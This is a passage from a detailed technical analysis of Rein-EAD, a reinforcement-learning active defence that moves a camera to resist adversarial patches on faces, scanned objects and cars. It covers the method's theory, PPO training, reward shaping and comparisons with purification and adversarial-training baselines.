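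### Theorem 3.7

Yang and colleagues present a theorem to show that whole-trajectory exploration is at least as good as greedy exploration. They define the whole-trajectory policy π* as

π* = the policy π that maximises H( y ) − H( y | b_{H−1}, o_H )

where the subscript H is the horizon, the number of the last step. The expression is the total information gained by the end of the episode. Theorem 3.7 states that this total is at least as large under π* as under the greedy policy.

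The greedy policy cannot achieve a higher total than π*, because π* is defined as the available policy with the highest total and the greedy policy is one of those available. The published proof first splits each total into gains at individual steps, but its last step uses the same fact that π* is the maximiser.

To split up the totals, Yang and colleagues assume that updating the belief loses no information, so that the old belief and the new image could in principle be recovered from the new belief. The real system does not satisfy this assumption, since its backbone reduces an image of 37,632 values to 512 numbers before the transformer processes it. The inequality still holds, because it follows from the definition alone. But assuming no information loss undermines their commentary, where they name that loss as one of two main reasons why greedy policies do worse.

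Yang and colleagues add that the two policies tie only if the problem has "optimal substructure", meaning roughly that the best plan consists of the best individual steps. Their proof treats this as equivalent to equal gains at every step. But two policies can have equal totals without equal gains at every step, for example if one gains 1 bit and then half a bit while the other gains half a bit and then 1.

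The theorem does not establish how large the advantage is, and it could be zero. It also does not show that reinforcement learning will find π*. Only experiments can therefore show whether Rein-EAD is better than EAD.

### When greedy choice is nearly optimal

In *Adaptive Submodularity* (2011), Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause proved a guarantee for greedy choice in problems with diminishing returns. It requires that an extra observation never reduce the expected value of what the agent has, and that the expected benefit of any particular observation never grow as the agent collects others. If both conditions hold, a greedy policy limited to k observations achieves, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best possible policy could achieve with k.

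Information gain meets the first condition, since another view cannot increase uncertainty on average, but it can break the second. In the example of the matching marks, a view of the right cheek gives no information at first, but it gives one bit after the camera has seen the left cheek. The basic guarantee also assumes that the agent can choose any observation at any time, which the camera in the four-person example could not do.

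Nearby views of a face probably repeat much of the same information, so extra views would tend to give diminishing returns, and choosing them greedily would be hard to beat by much. An adversarial patch might change this if one view helps the defender interpret another, for instance by showing that the features around the eyes belong to a pair of glasses. Neither Tsinghua paper establishes which case applies in its simulator.

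## How does reinforcement learning train the defender, and what does the uncertainty-based reward do?

Wu and colleagues trained EAD through a differentiable simulator and judged each camera movement only by the error after the next view. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a differentiable simulator, because it learns from the results of trial movements and treats everything outside the policy as a black box. It can also judge a movement by the errors after later views.

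A gradient through the renderer shows which way to turn the camera, but a reinforcement learning trial shows only how well one particular turn worked, so reinforcement learning needs many trials. Yang and colleagues trained Rein-EAD for 150,000 episodes on scanned objects and for 10,000 in each of two car-detection environments.

### Algorithm 1

The training procedure, Algorithm 1 in the Rein-EAD paper, repeats a cycle of four steps:

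1. The current policy moves the camera around a batch of training scenes. The program records every view, belief, movement and reward, together with the true label of each scene.
2. For each recorded movement, the program estimates the advantage: how much better the rest of the episode went than episodes usually go from that belief.
3. It adjusts the policy's parameters φ so that movements with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
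4. It adjusts the perception model's parameters θ to lower the prediction loss and the entropy of the predictions.

Steps 3 and 4 alternate, with one gradient step for each network on every small batch of recordings. The program then collects new recordings with the updated networks. EAD uses random-noise patches, while Yang and colleagues used patches they had computed before training by running PGD against the backbone.

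The policy has to try different movements so that they can be compared. For the scanned objects, its network outputs a viewing angle, and during training the program draws the movement from a bell curve of fixed width centred on that angle. At test time, the camera follows the network's output exactly.

Estimating the advantage requires a forecast. A small extra network called the value head reads the belief b and predicts the total reward still to come, V(b). After a movement that earns reward r and changes the belief from b to b′, the forecast error is

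δ = r + γV(b′) − V(b)

The discount factor γ, 0.95 in all the experiments, makes later rewards count slightly less. A positive δ means the movement worked out better than forecast. Algorithm 1 allows any method of turning these errors into advantages. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) adds a movement's own δ to those of later movements, which get progressively smaller weights. This can credit a movement with a benefit that appears several views later.

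### How PPO limits each update

Step 3 uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced at OpenAI. The recordings come from the old policy, so they become a less reliable guide as the policy changes. Simpler methods make one update and then collect new data, because repeated updates on the same recordings often change the policy too much and ruin it. PPO reuses the recordings for several updates but removes the incentive to move far from the old policy.

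It does this by comparing how likely each recorded movement is under the new and old policies:

R = π(a | b; φ) / π(a | b; φ_old)

A ratio of 1.5 means the movement has become 50% more likely. PPO then maximises the average over all recorded movements of

min( R · Â, clip(R, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â )

where Â is the estimated advantage. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2, and four cases can arise outside them:

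| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Term PPO uses | Does this movement still affect the update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes, it becomes more likely |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Yes, it becomes less likely |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No |

In the first row, a good movement is already 50% more likely, and making it even more likely would not raise the objective. In the third row, a bad movement has become more likely by mistake. Taking the minimum keeps the full penalty, so the next update can correct this.

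The ratio can still go beyond this limit. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that a movement stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio has left the range in the direction its advantage favours. Nothing then pulls the ratio back, and updates for other movements can push it further out.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With clipping at ε = 0.2, PPO averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, mainly because the trained policy scored far below the random one on one task. The best version that penalised changes to the policy instead of clipping the ratio averaged 0.74.

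Yang and colleagues' Algorithm 1 resets φ_old at the start of every pass through the recordings, whereas Schulman and colleagues measure the ratio against the policy that made the recordings. On a second pass, a movement's probability could rise to about 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times its original value before clipping. Yang and colleagues list only two updates per cycle, so the effect is probably small, and the reset may just be an error in the printed pseudocode.

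### Two training phases

Before the cycle begins, the perception model trains alone on views from random movements, as in EAD. In the face experiments, 40 passes of joint training followed. Pretraining matters even more for Rein-EAD because the reward comes from the perception model's loss. If that model cannot yet recognise anyone, changes in its loss reveal little about which views are useful.

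The first phase took about two and a half hours on four GPUs, and the second took about 12 hours on eight. The total is roughly 107 GPU hours, well below the 188 in the paper's comparison with other defences. The two totals may not measure the same thing, since the comparison is based on a single GPU and smaller batches.

To test these choices, Yang and colleagues tracked the loss at the end of each episode for three versions of the system. The version with pretraining started better than the one without it, and its loss fell to about 0.01. The third version left the perception loss out of joint training, and its loss rose quickly, fluctuated wildly and never converged.

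Yang and colleagues explain that the supervised term keeps the perception model accurate and protects training from a noisy reward signal. The architecture suggests a more specific reason for the term, because a single transformer produces both the merged face embedding and the camera movement. If the policy updates also change that transformer, only the perception loss keeps the embedding useful for recognising faces. Without that loss, the embedding could get worse, which would make the rewards less meaningful and the next policy update more damaging. Either way, the system learned to recognise faces from labelled examples, and reinforcement learning trained its choice of views.

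### The reward

The reward for the movement that leads to view t is

rₜ = Lₜ₋₁ − γLₜ

where Lₜ is the prediction loss after view t, measured against the true label. In the face experiments, this is again the negative logarithm (here the natural one) of the correct person's probability. The reward is high when the loss falls sharply.

Suppose the wearer of the adversarial glasses appears in four views, numbered 0 to 3, and the losses are 2.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 0.3.

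| View | Loss | Probability of the correct person | Reward for moving here | Reward after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 14% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.2 | 30% | 2.0 − 0.95 × 1.2 = 0.86 | 0.860 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 22% | 1.2 − 0.95 × 1.5 = −0.225 | −0.214 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 74% | 1.5 − 0.95 × 0.3 = 1.215 | 1.097 |

The discounted rewards add up to 1.743. The first and last losses alone give the same number: 2.0 − 0.95³ × 0.3 = 1.743. In general, for an episode with H movements,

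r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H = (L₀ − γL₁) + (γL₁ − γ²L₂) + … + (γᴴ⁻¹L_{H−1} − γᴴL_H) = L₀ − γᴴL_H

In this telescoping sum, every loss between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The first loss L₀ does not depend on the policy, because the camera has not moved yet. The policy can therefore raise its total reward only by lowering the final loss.

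The movement to view 2 shows how this differs from greedy exploration. It raised the loss and earned a negative reward, but the total reward from that point onwards was −0.225 + 0.95 × 1.215 = 0.929, because the movement put the camera where it could reach the revealing last view. If the value head had predicted less than 0.929, the movement would get a positive advantage and become more likely. EAD's training could not credit the movement for the reward that came later.

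The sum matches the goal of a low final loss only if all episodes have the same length. After 15 movements, the final loss has a weight of 0.95¹⁵, or 0.46, which is harmless when the weight is the same for every policy. But if the defender could choose when to stop, the discount would favour delay, because a final loss of 1.0 would be penalised by 0.95 after one movement and by only 0.46 after 15. Anyone who adapted this reward to a camera that stops once its prediction is confident enough would have to correct for this.

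### Potential-based reward shaping

Reward shaping, which gives a reward at every step to speed up learning, can teach the wrong behaviour. If the training program rewarded every fall in the loss but did not penalise increases, the camera might get more reward by alternating between confusing and clear views than by settling on a good answer.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids this:

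F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after a movement, and the potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Adding F to an existing reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus based on transitions between states may change the optimal policy, unless more is known about the problem. They traced some well-known bugs in shaped rewards to bonuses that lacked this form. With a potential-based bonus, moving in a loop does not help. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps of a loop may still earn a positive bonus, but the discounted total depends only on where the path begins and ends.

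Rein-EAD's reward has this form if the potential is the negative loss, Φ = −L, since γ(−Lₜ) − (−Lₜ₋₁) = Lₜ₋₁ − γLₜ. But the theorem is about a bonus added to another reward, and Rein-EAD has no other reward. Without one, every policy is equally good, so a bonus that left their ranking unchanged would leave nothing to learn.

The last step of the episode resolves this. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), shaping changes the total reward of an episode by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s_T is the last state. The first term shrinks to zero in a task that never ends, but it remains in an episode that does end and can change which policy is best. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore requires the potential to be zero in every terminal state. Rein-EAD's final potential is −L_H instead, and it is the only part of the total reward that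 depends on where the camera goes. If it were zero in the four-view example, the last reward would be 1.5 instead of 1.215, and the total would be exactly 2.0 wherever the camera went.

The theorem does apply if the same reward is split differently. The base reward is then a single penalty of −γL_H for the last movement, and the shaping potential is −L at every view except the last, where it is zero. In the example, the last movement earns a base reward of −0.285 and a bonus of 1.5, giving the same total of 1.215 as before. With this split, the theorem guarantees that the step-by-step reward and the single final penalty have the same optimal policy. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives up this guarantee to speed up learning, deliberately leaving terminal potentials non-zero even though this can change the optimal policy.

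The loss also differs from an ordinary potential because it depends on the belief, and so on all the earlier views, and because it changes as the perception model learns. Neither difference breaks the guarantee. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials that depend on the history of states, and *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) credits Devlin and Kudenko with a 2012 extension to potentials that vary over time. But in Rein-EAD the final loss is also the goal, so the best policy can change during training. For example, a side view of the face might be useless to the perception model at first and become decisive as the model learns.

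Since shaping does not change the optimal policy, its benefit has to be faster learning, and this comes while the value head is still inaccurate. With a perfect value head there would be no benefit, because the bonus adds γΦ(b′) − Φ(b) to the reward, the correct forecast V(b) falls by Φ(b), and the forecast error δ is unchanged. With a single penalty at the end, the value head has to learn from scratch how large the final loss tends to be from each belief. With Yang and colleagues' reward, outputting zero for every belief amounts to forecasting that the loss will stay about the same, which is a reasonable first guess.

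### What "uncertainty-oriented" means

Yang and colleagues call their method uncertainty-oriented reward shaping, but the reward uses the model's loss rather than a measure of its uncertainty. Computing the loss requires the true label, which is available during training. When the system is in use, it isn't told whether the face belongs to the wearer or the victim, so it can't compute a reward, and the camera follows the trained policy.

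Entropy enters in step 4 of the algorithm, where the perception model learns to minimise

L(ŷₜ, y) + λ · H(ŷₜ)

summed over all the views. Here H(ŷₜ) is the entropy of the prediction and λ sets its weight. The paper's stated objective for the whole system contains the same two terms, though only for the last view. Its appendix claims that the reward aligns with this objective, but the derivation covers only the loss. A reward that matched both terms would be

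rₜ = (Lₜ₋₁ + λHₜ₋₁) − γ(Lₜ + λHₜ)

The importance of the missing part depends on λ, and the paper's tables of settings do not give its value. Training the perception model on every view, not just the last, makes sense because the reward for each movement depends on the predictions before and after it.

The entropy penalty makes the perception model slightly overconfident. If the evidence gives a 70% chance that the face is the wearer's, the ordinary loss is lowest when the model outputs 70%. With the penalty added at λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at about 72%. Yang and colleagues justify the penalty by describing high entropy as typical of adversarial examples, citing Smith and Gal. But Smith and Gal found very low entropy under their two stronger attacks.

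The name "uncertainty-based reward" fits in one sense, because the bound on EAD's classification loss implies that once the model uses its evidence as well as it can, only more informative views can reduce its average loss further. The entropy of the model's own prediction is not tied to the correct label in this way.

### How an entropy reward can favour a mistake

The earlier two-candidate example shows the difference. After one deceptive view, the wearer's true identity has a probability of 10%, and the camera can move either to a view where the patch still works or to one where it fails. The table gives the reward for each movement in bits, using the same odds as before and γ = 0.95.

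| Second view | Probability of the truth afterwards | Reward for lower entropy | Reward for lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch works | 1.2% | +0.38 | −2.72 |
| Patch fails | 31% | −0.38 | +1.71 |

The two rewards have opposite signs, and the entropy reward favours the view that confirms the error.

Planning further ahead doesn't solve this. The entropy reward telescopes too, so its total over an episode depends only on the entropy at the start and end. After four views, three of them clean, the true class has a probability of 88% and the entropy is still 0.54 bits, compared with almost zero after four deceptive views. A far-sighted policy with this reward would therefore choose the four deceptive views.

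### The reward comparison

Yang and colleagues trained Rein-EAD with two alternative rewards. The first, Hₜ₋₁ − γHₜ, rewards a fall in entropy and does not use the labels. The second is a binary success reward, which is 1 when the probability of the correct person exceeds 95% and 0 otherwise. The binary reward cannot favour a confident mistake, but it gives little guidance. For example, it would be 0 throughout the earlier four-view episode, which ended at 74%, just as it would if the model had settled on the victim.

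They tested each version against EoT and three other attacks, none of which accounts for the defence. MIM is an iterative attack that adds momentum to its steps. GenAP searches for patches among the outputs of an image generator. 3DAdv, short for Face3DAdv, also uses a generator and optimises the patch to work from many viewing angles. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns are attack success rates.

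| Reward | Accuracy without attack | MIM | EoT | GenAP | 3DAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in entropy | 88.67 | 3.15 | 2.11 | 4.21 | 11.42 |
| Binary success | 88.62 | 3.22 | 3.26 | 5.94 | 10.86 |
| Fall in loss (Rein-EAD) | 89.03 | 2.10 | 1.06 | 3.15 | 7.37 |

The last row comes from the paper's main results for impersonation attacks because the reward comparison seems to contain an error. The comparison lists the four attack success rates against Rein-EAD as 2.10, 3.15, 7.37 and 4.21, and the appendix repeats them. The EoT figure of 1.06 appears to have been left out, which would have moved the next two figures one column to the left. The 4.21 in the last column matches the result for an adaptive attack in another of the paper's tables, where it comes directly after the 3DAdv figure. The mistake makes Rein-EAD look better against 3DAdv than it was, and worse against GenAP.

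Yang and colleagues' reward is the best in every column, but mostly by only one to three percentage points. Against 3DAdv, it beats the entropy reward by 4.1 points and the binary reward by 3.5, or about four face pairs in a test of 100. Rein-EAD's result against 3DAdv had a standard deviation of 1.3 points over five runs. The paper gives no standard deviations for the alternatives, so the advantage is plausible but not firmly established.

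Yang and colleagues attribute the entropy reward's weakness against 3DAdv to confident mistakes. The results fit this explanation, because the gap is widest for 3DAdv, which was designed to work from many angles. But the binary reward was nearly as weak against 3DAdv, and it does not favour confident mistakes. They attribute its weakness to slow learning, so the two rewards may have failed for different reasons, but the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

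During training, the final loss came close to zero within about 4,000 iterations with either the entropy reward or the loss reward. With the binary reward, training was unstable and the loss levelled off at a high value, yet this version ended up about as robust as the entropy version. One possible reason is that the perception model learned from labelled views in all three cases and provided much of the robustness whichever reward trained the policy. That would also explain why the entropy reward did so little harm. If the labels keep the model's confidence roughly in line with its accuracy on the training patches, a fall in entropy usually means that the model is getting closer to the right answer.

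## Does moving beat adversarial training and purification?

Rein-EAD let through between 7% and 11% of 3DAdv's impersonation attempts, depending on its reward. This justifies moving the camera only if fixed-camera defences do worse. Yang and colleagues compared Rein-EAD with adversarial training and several purifiers on faces, scanned objects and cars. The attacks discussed here were designed to fool the recognition network, without accounting for any defence around it. Rein-EAD scored better than every passive defence against all of these attacks. Some of its leads are large, but others are too small to distinguish from chance, and parts of the comparison gave it an advantage.

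### Faces

The face test used 100 pairs of identities from CelebA-3D, the 3D heads that EG3D reconstructed from celebrity photographs. The reconstructions are recognisable but imperfect, with rendered views averaging a similarity of 0.58 to the original photograph, where 1 is the maximum and about 0.2 is enough for a match. Each attacker had 150 rounds to optimise a patch covering 8% of the image.

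SAC and PatchZero both need a network that outlines the patch. Yang and colleagues trained one version of this network on random noise and another on patches made with EoT. The table shows results for the EoT-trained versions. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns are attack success rates.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | EoT, impersonation | 3DAdv, impersonation | EoT, dodging | 3DAdv, dodging |
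|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.86 | 100.00 | 89.00 | 100.00 | 98.00 |
| LGS | 83.50 | 7.21 | 30.61 | 52.63 | 77.89 |
| SAC | 80.55 | 3.16 | 22.11 | 78.57 | 85.85 |
| PatchZero | 85.85 | 3.16 | 27.34 | 6.25 | 20.41 |
| DOA | 79.55 | 89.89 | 89.89 | 67.42 | 95.51 |
| EAD | 90.45 | 3.09 | 7.21 | 0.00 | 13.68 |
| Rein-EAD | 89.03 | 1.06 | 7.37 | 2.04 | 13.54 |

(The paper's appendix swaps the two undefended 3DAdv figures, 89 and 98, which makes little difference here.)

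These results are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Rein-EAD's 7.37% is consistent with 7 successful attacks in 95 attempts and SAC's 22.11% with 21 in 95, presumably because the count leaves out pairs that the defence got wrong even without a patch. One pair therefore changes a result by about a percentage point. Allowing for sampling error, Rein-EAD's 15-point lead over SAC against 3DAdv impersonation could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 25 points, so it is very probably real. Its 7-point lead over PatchZero against dodging could be anywhere from about −4 to 17 points, so it might be luck. Its lead over SAC and PatchZero against EoT impersonation is only two pairs.

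SAC did well against impersonation and very badly against dodging. It enlarges the area it has outlined into a square and removes the whole square, which on a face can include the eyes and nose. This ruins an impersonation, but it also prevents the recogniser from matching the wearer, which is what a dodging attacker wants. PatchZero, which used the same outlining network in this experiment but didn't enlarge the area, did much better.

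Reinforcement learning made no visible difference here. Under 3DAdv, EAD and Rein-EAD were within 0.2 points of each other for both impersonation and dodging. Against GenAP dodging, EAD did slightly better, at 2.10% compared with 5.15% for Rein-EAD.

EAD also provides the cleanest comparison between moving and purifying, because it was trained only on random noise and the purifiers have noise-trained versions too. Against 3DAdv, noise-trained SAC let through 65% of impersonation attempts and 79% of dodging attempts, noise-trained PatchZero let through 46% and 57%, and EAD let through 7% and 14%. Rein-EAD was trained on about 50,000 examples with patches that PGD had optimised against the same backbone the attackers later used, so the fair comparison is with the EoT-trained purifiers.

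### Scanned objects

OmniObject3D is a collection of scans of real objects. Yang and colleagues dropped the rarest classes, leaving 176, with 4,409 objects for training and 1,192 for testing. The attacker repaints part of the object's surface, so the patch follows its curves. From the front, the patch covers 20% of the box around the object. At each step, MeshAdv, the attack best suited to a moving camera, averages over 128 views drawn from the range in which Rein-EAD can move.

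This test adds two purifiers, DIFFender and PAD. PAD uses Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, to find regions that don't belong with their surroundings, and it needs no training on patches. The test leaves out EAD because the renderer cannot provide the gradients EAD needs. SAC and PatchZero are again the versions trained with EoT.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | MIM | EoT | MeshAdv |
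|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.17 | 100.00 | 93.72 | 96.19 |
| LGS | 85.91 | 18.36 | 61.91 | 64.55 |
| DIFFender | 80.20 | 20.61 | 54.71 | 61.40 |
| PAD | 87.16 | 25.31 | 27.14 | 29.45 |
| SAC | 88.00 | 10.30 | 9.53 | 10.49 |
| PatchZero | 88.00 | 5.34 | 5.34 | 7.53 |
| DOA | 87.33 | 6.63 | 6.53 | 7.30 |
| Rein-EAD | 88.93 | 3.21 | 4.15 | 4.34 |

These figures are more reliable than the face test's because they come from over ten times as many cases. Rein-EAD's 4.34% under MeshAdv is consistent with 46 failures among the 1,060 objects it classified correctly without a patch, and DOA's 7.30% with 76 among 1,041. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but Rein-EAD's 1.2-point lead over PatchZero under EoT could be. Even the lead over DOA is small compared with what the passive defences had already achieved, since DOA and PatchZero each prevented more than 90% of MeshAdv's successes.

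The camera could also move much more freely than in the face test, up to 90° to either side and 90° upwards. From a full side view, a patch on the front of an object is edge-on or out of sight. The limits on the face camera ruled out such views. Part of Rein-EAD's lead on objects may therefore come from moving to where the patch barely shows. This is a good tactic for a real robot, but it is easier than getting the right answer while the patch stays in view.

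### Why DOA failed on faces and worked on objects

DOA stopped almost nothing in the face test but was among the best passive defences on objects. Part of the difference probably comes from how Yang and colleagues trained it. For faces, they used 10 PGD steps of 2/255, so no pixel in a training patch could change by more than 20/255, or 8% of the brightness range. The MIM and EoT attacks in the test took 150 steps of 1.5/255, enough to move a pixel across most of the range. For objects, they trained DOA with 30 steps of 8/255, enough to cover nearly the whole range. The original DOA paper used 30 or 50 steps for faces, and its network resisted adversarial glasses well.

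The attackers may also have targeted different networks. DOA has no separate module that an attacker could ignore, because the retrained network is the defence. On faces, its results are identical under 3DAdv and the adaptive attack, which suggests that the attackers computed their patches on DOA's own network. On objects, the adaptive attack succeeded far more often than MeshAdv, which suggests that MeshAdv's patches came from the original network. If so, DOA faced a better-informed attacker on faces than the purifiers did, and its near-total failure on faces is weak evidence about adversarial training in general.

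### Cars

In the driving tests, the attacker uses a patch on the side of a car to keep a YOLO detector from detecting the car. The patch covers a quarter of the box around the car in the camera's first view. The score is average precision, averaged over a range of thresholds for how closely the predicted box must match the true one, and a higher score is better for the defender.

Yang and colleagues used two environments. The simpler one had 1,000 cars generated by EG3D against blank backgrounds, 200 of them for testing. The other was CARLA, a photorealistic driving simulator with streets and buildings. The versions of SAC and PatchZero used here were trained with EoT.

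| Defence | EG3D cars, no attack | EG3D cars, EoT | CARLA, no attack | CARLA, EoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.55 | 9.06 | 80.97 | 28.47 |
| LGS | 87.81 | 43.15 | 80.32 | 74.73 |
| SAC | 88.55 | 70.10 | 79.28 | 31.68 |
| PatchZero | 88.55 | 85.31 | 80.91 | 76.10 |
| EAD | 92.50 | 91.61 | – | – |
| Rein-EAD | 94.26 | 92.09 | 83.15 | 82.82 |

Under EoT, Rein-EAD beat PatchZero by 6.8 points on the EG3D cars and 6.7 in CARLA. It also beat PatchZero when there was no patch, by 5.7 points on the EG3D cars and 2.2 in CARLA. So most of the lead on the EG3D cars is a general benefit of seeing the car from several sides, and the attack adds only about one point. In CARLA, the attack accounts for about 4.5 of the 6.7 points.

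SAC failed in CARLA for the same reason it struggled with dodging. It found the patches but then covered so much of the car that the detector missed the car.

Yang and colleagues used all 41 vehicle models in CARLA 0.9.14 for both training and testing. The test placed the cars in new locations, so it shows that Rein-EAD can detect familiar cars when the surroundings change. The undefended detector had seen the same models, so the comparison isn't obviously unfair, but it gives little evidence of how either system would perform on a car that neither has seen. The 200 test cars in the EG3D environment were new to the defenders.

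### An earlier, smaller gain

In 2024, Wu and colleagues gave EAD a harder driving test. They trained it in an EG3D environment and tested it in CARLA-GEAR, a set of tools for measuring robustness in CARLA. The 360 test scenes had patches on billboards rather than on cars, and the detector was Mask R-CNN. Without an attack, average precision was 46.6 both with EAD and with no defence. Under the MIM attack, it was 30.6 with no defence, 36.5 with LGS and 39.4 with EAD. EAD recovered 55% of the lost precision and LGS 37%. Against TIM, a related attack, EAD's lead over LGS was only 1.5 points.

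Rein-EAD recovered nearly all the lost performance in CARLA, but it had trained in the same simulator, with the same vehicles and patches of the same size. The two tests also used different detectors, scores and patch positions, so comparing their results does not measure how much reinforcement learning improved on EAD. The CARLA-GEAR result is probably a better guide to how a defender performs in an environment it did not train in.

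### The "95% reduction"

Wu and colleagues reported that EAD reduced the average attack success rate by 95%, and Yang and colleagues repeated the figure for Rein-EAD. The reduction is the share of previously successful attacks that now fail. If the success rate drops from 89% to 7.37%, the reduction is 1 − 7.37/89, or 91.7%.

Averaged over the four attacks on faces, for both impersonation and dodging, the reduction is 95.4% for Rein-EAD and also 95.4% for EAD. The claim is therefore accurate as an average over attacks that ignore the defence. The individual results vary more:

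| Test | Reduction with Rein-EAD | Reduction with the best passive defence |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, EoT impersonation | 98.9% | 96.8% |
| Faces, EoT dodging | 98.0% | 93.8% |
| Faces, 3DAdv impersonation | 91.7% | 75.2% |
| Faces, 3DAdv dodging | 86.2% | 79.2% |
| Objects, MeshAdv | 95.5% | 92.4% |

The 95% average includes MIM, which optimises its patch for a single view and so should be easy for a moving camera to defeat. Against 3DAdv, which allows for many viewing angles, the reduction is below 95% for both impersonation and dodging. A 95% reduction is also not very distinctive, since PatchZero and DOA both achieved over 92% against MeshAdv. Yang and colleagues say the figure holds across a range of tasks, but it can only apply to faces and objects because they do not report attack success rates for the driving tests.

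### Accuracy, training time and speed

Adversarial training and purification often make a system less accurate when nobody is attacking it, but Rein-EAD did not. On 2,000 unpatched face pairs, it scored 89.03%, compared with 88.86% for the undefended recogniser. The difference is three or four pairs, well within sampling error, though Yang and colleagues present it as an improvement. JPEG compression, which only removes detail, scored 89.98% on the same test.

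A tie is still a good result, because PatchZero lost 3 points on these faces, SAC lost 8 and DOA lost 9. The loss depends on the task, however, as SAC and PatchZero each lost only 0.2 points on the scanned objects.

Training time and speed come from tests on a single graphics card:

| Defence | Training, GPU hours | Reported time per case |
|---|---|---|
| DOA | 376 | 8.1 ms |
| PatchZero | 104 (shared with SAC) | 11.9 ms |
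| SAC | 104 (shared with PatchZero) | 26.4 ms |
| EAD | 175 | 11.5 ms |
| Rein-EAD | 188 | 11.5 ms |

By these figures, Rein-EAD takes nearly twice as long to train as the purifiers and half as long as DOA. If the 107 GPU hours implied by the paper's description of its training run are more accurate, Rein-EAD takes about as long as the purifiers. DOA spends most of its training time computing new patches. Training it properly on faces, with 30 rounds per patch instead of 10, could take up to three times as long. Rein-EAD computes its patches once, in about 20 minutes on eight graphics cards.

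The 11.5 ms for Rein-EAD appears to cover only one view. The backbone takes 8.13 ms, the transformer 3.19 ms and the policy 0.18 ms, and DOA takes almost the same time, 8.1 ms, to run the same type of backbone on a single image. EAD and Rein-EAD also have identical times, even though Rein-EAD can take four times as many views. If so, a full 16-view episode would take about 184 ms, 15 times as long as PatchZero takes for its one image.

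Neither figure includes the time needed to move the camera, which is zero in a simulator. A real camera would have to move and settle up to 15 times, and the person or car in front of it might move in the meantime. That delay may be acceptable at a passport gate, but in a car approaching a junction it could matter more than the few points of accuracy gained.

### How fair was the comparison?

The passive defences judged one image each, while Rein-EAD could use up to 16 in the face test. Gathering more images is part of active defence, but a purifier could also process 16 images and combine the results by a simple vote or average. Neither Tsinghua paper tests PatchZero or LGS this way. The tables show that a whole system with many views beats a purifier with one, but not how much of the difference comes from the extra images. The same problem affects the clean scores on cars, where extra views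 helped even without an attack.

Yang and colleagues also configured every system in the comparison, including the rival defences. DOA's weak training on faces shows how much this can matter. They ran PatchZero with SAC's outlining network instead of training a separate one, reasoning that the two methods train theirs in almost the same way. That may be reasonable, but any weakness in the shared network counts against both methods. The baselines also changed from task to task. They list PAD and DIFFender as baselines for faces but report face results for neither, and the driving results leave out DOA as well.

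The comparison includes no certified defences, such as PatchCleanser. Their guarantees would probably have been of little use, because the face patches were at least four times as large as those in the main PatchCleanser and MRCert results. Including one would still have shown how well certified defences work in practice against patches larger than their guarantees cover.

### How strong are passive defences now?

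The best independent evidence comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a benchmark from the 2025 ICCV computer vision conference. The benchmark tested nine purifiers and similar defences on 11 person detectors, using the same patches and settings for each, and tested two certified defences separately. The full dataset contains 94 patches and 94,000 images. Without a defence, patches that hide people reduced average precision across the detectors to 30.7%.

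| Defence | Average precision under attack | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| DIFFender | 56.2% | 12.0% |

NutNet uses a network that has learned to reconstruct only clean images, and it masks any part of a picture that the network fails to reconstruct, treating it as a patch. NAPGuard detects patches and was designed with natural-looking ones in mind. Both date from 2024, before the Rein-EAD paper, but Yang and colleagues tested neither. PAD, the other leader, appears only in their object test, and it takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for most live cameras.

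The baselines were therefore not the strongest available, at least for object detection. This matters most in the driving tests, where NutNet and NAPGuard would have been natural comparisons but the only purifiers were JPEG, LGS, SAC and PatchZero. It is harder to tell how much those two would have narrowed Rein-EAD's lead, because the benchmark covers only the detection of people, uses a more lenient form of average precision, and omits PatchZero and DOA, the strongest passive defences in Yang and colleagues' tests.

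Rankings also depend heavily on training data. PAD beat SAC by 15 points in the benchmark, but on scanned objects the EoT-trained SAC let through about a third as many MeshAdv attacks as PAD. The benchmark's evaluators first ran SAC with its original weights, then retrained it and two other defences on their own collection of patches. SAC improved the most, by an average of 23 points over seven attacks, but NAPGuard scored highest after retraining, with 85% to 86% against five attacks represented in the new training data and 71% to 73% against two that were not. Retraining NAPGuard on Apricot, an older collection of about 1,000 images, lowered its score against AdvCloak from 52% to 44%.

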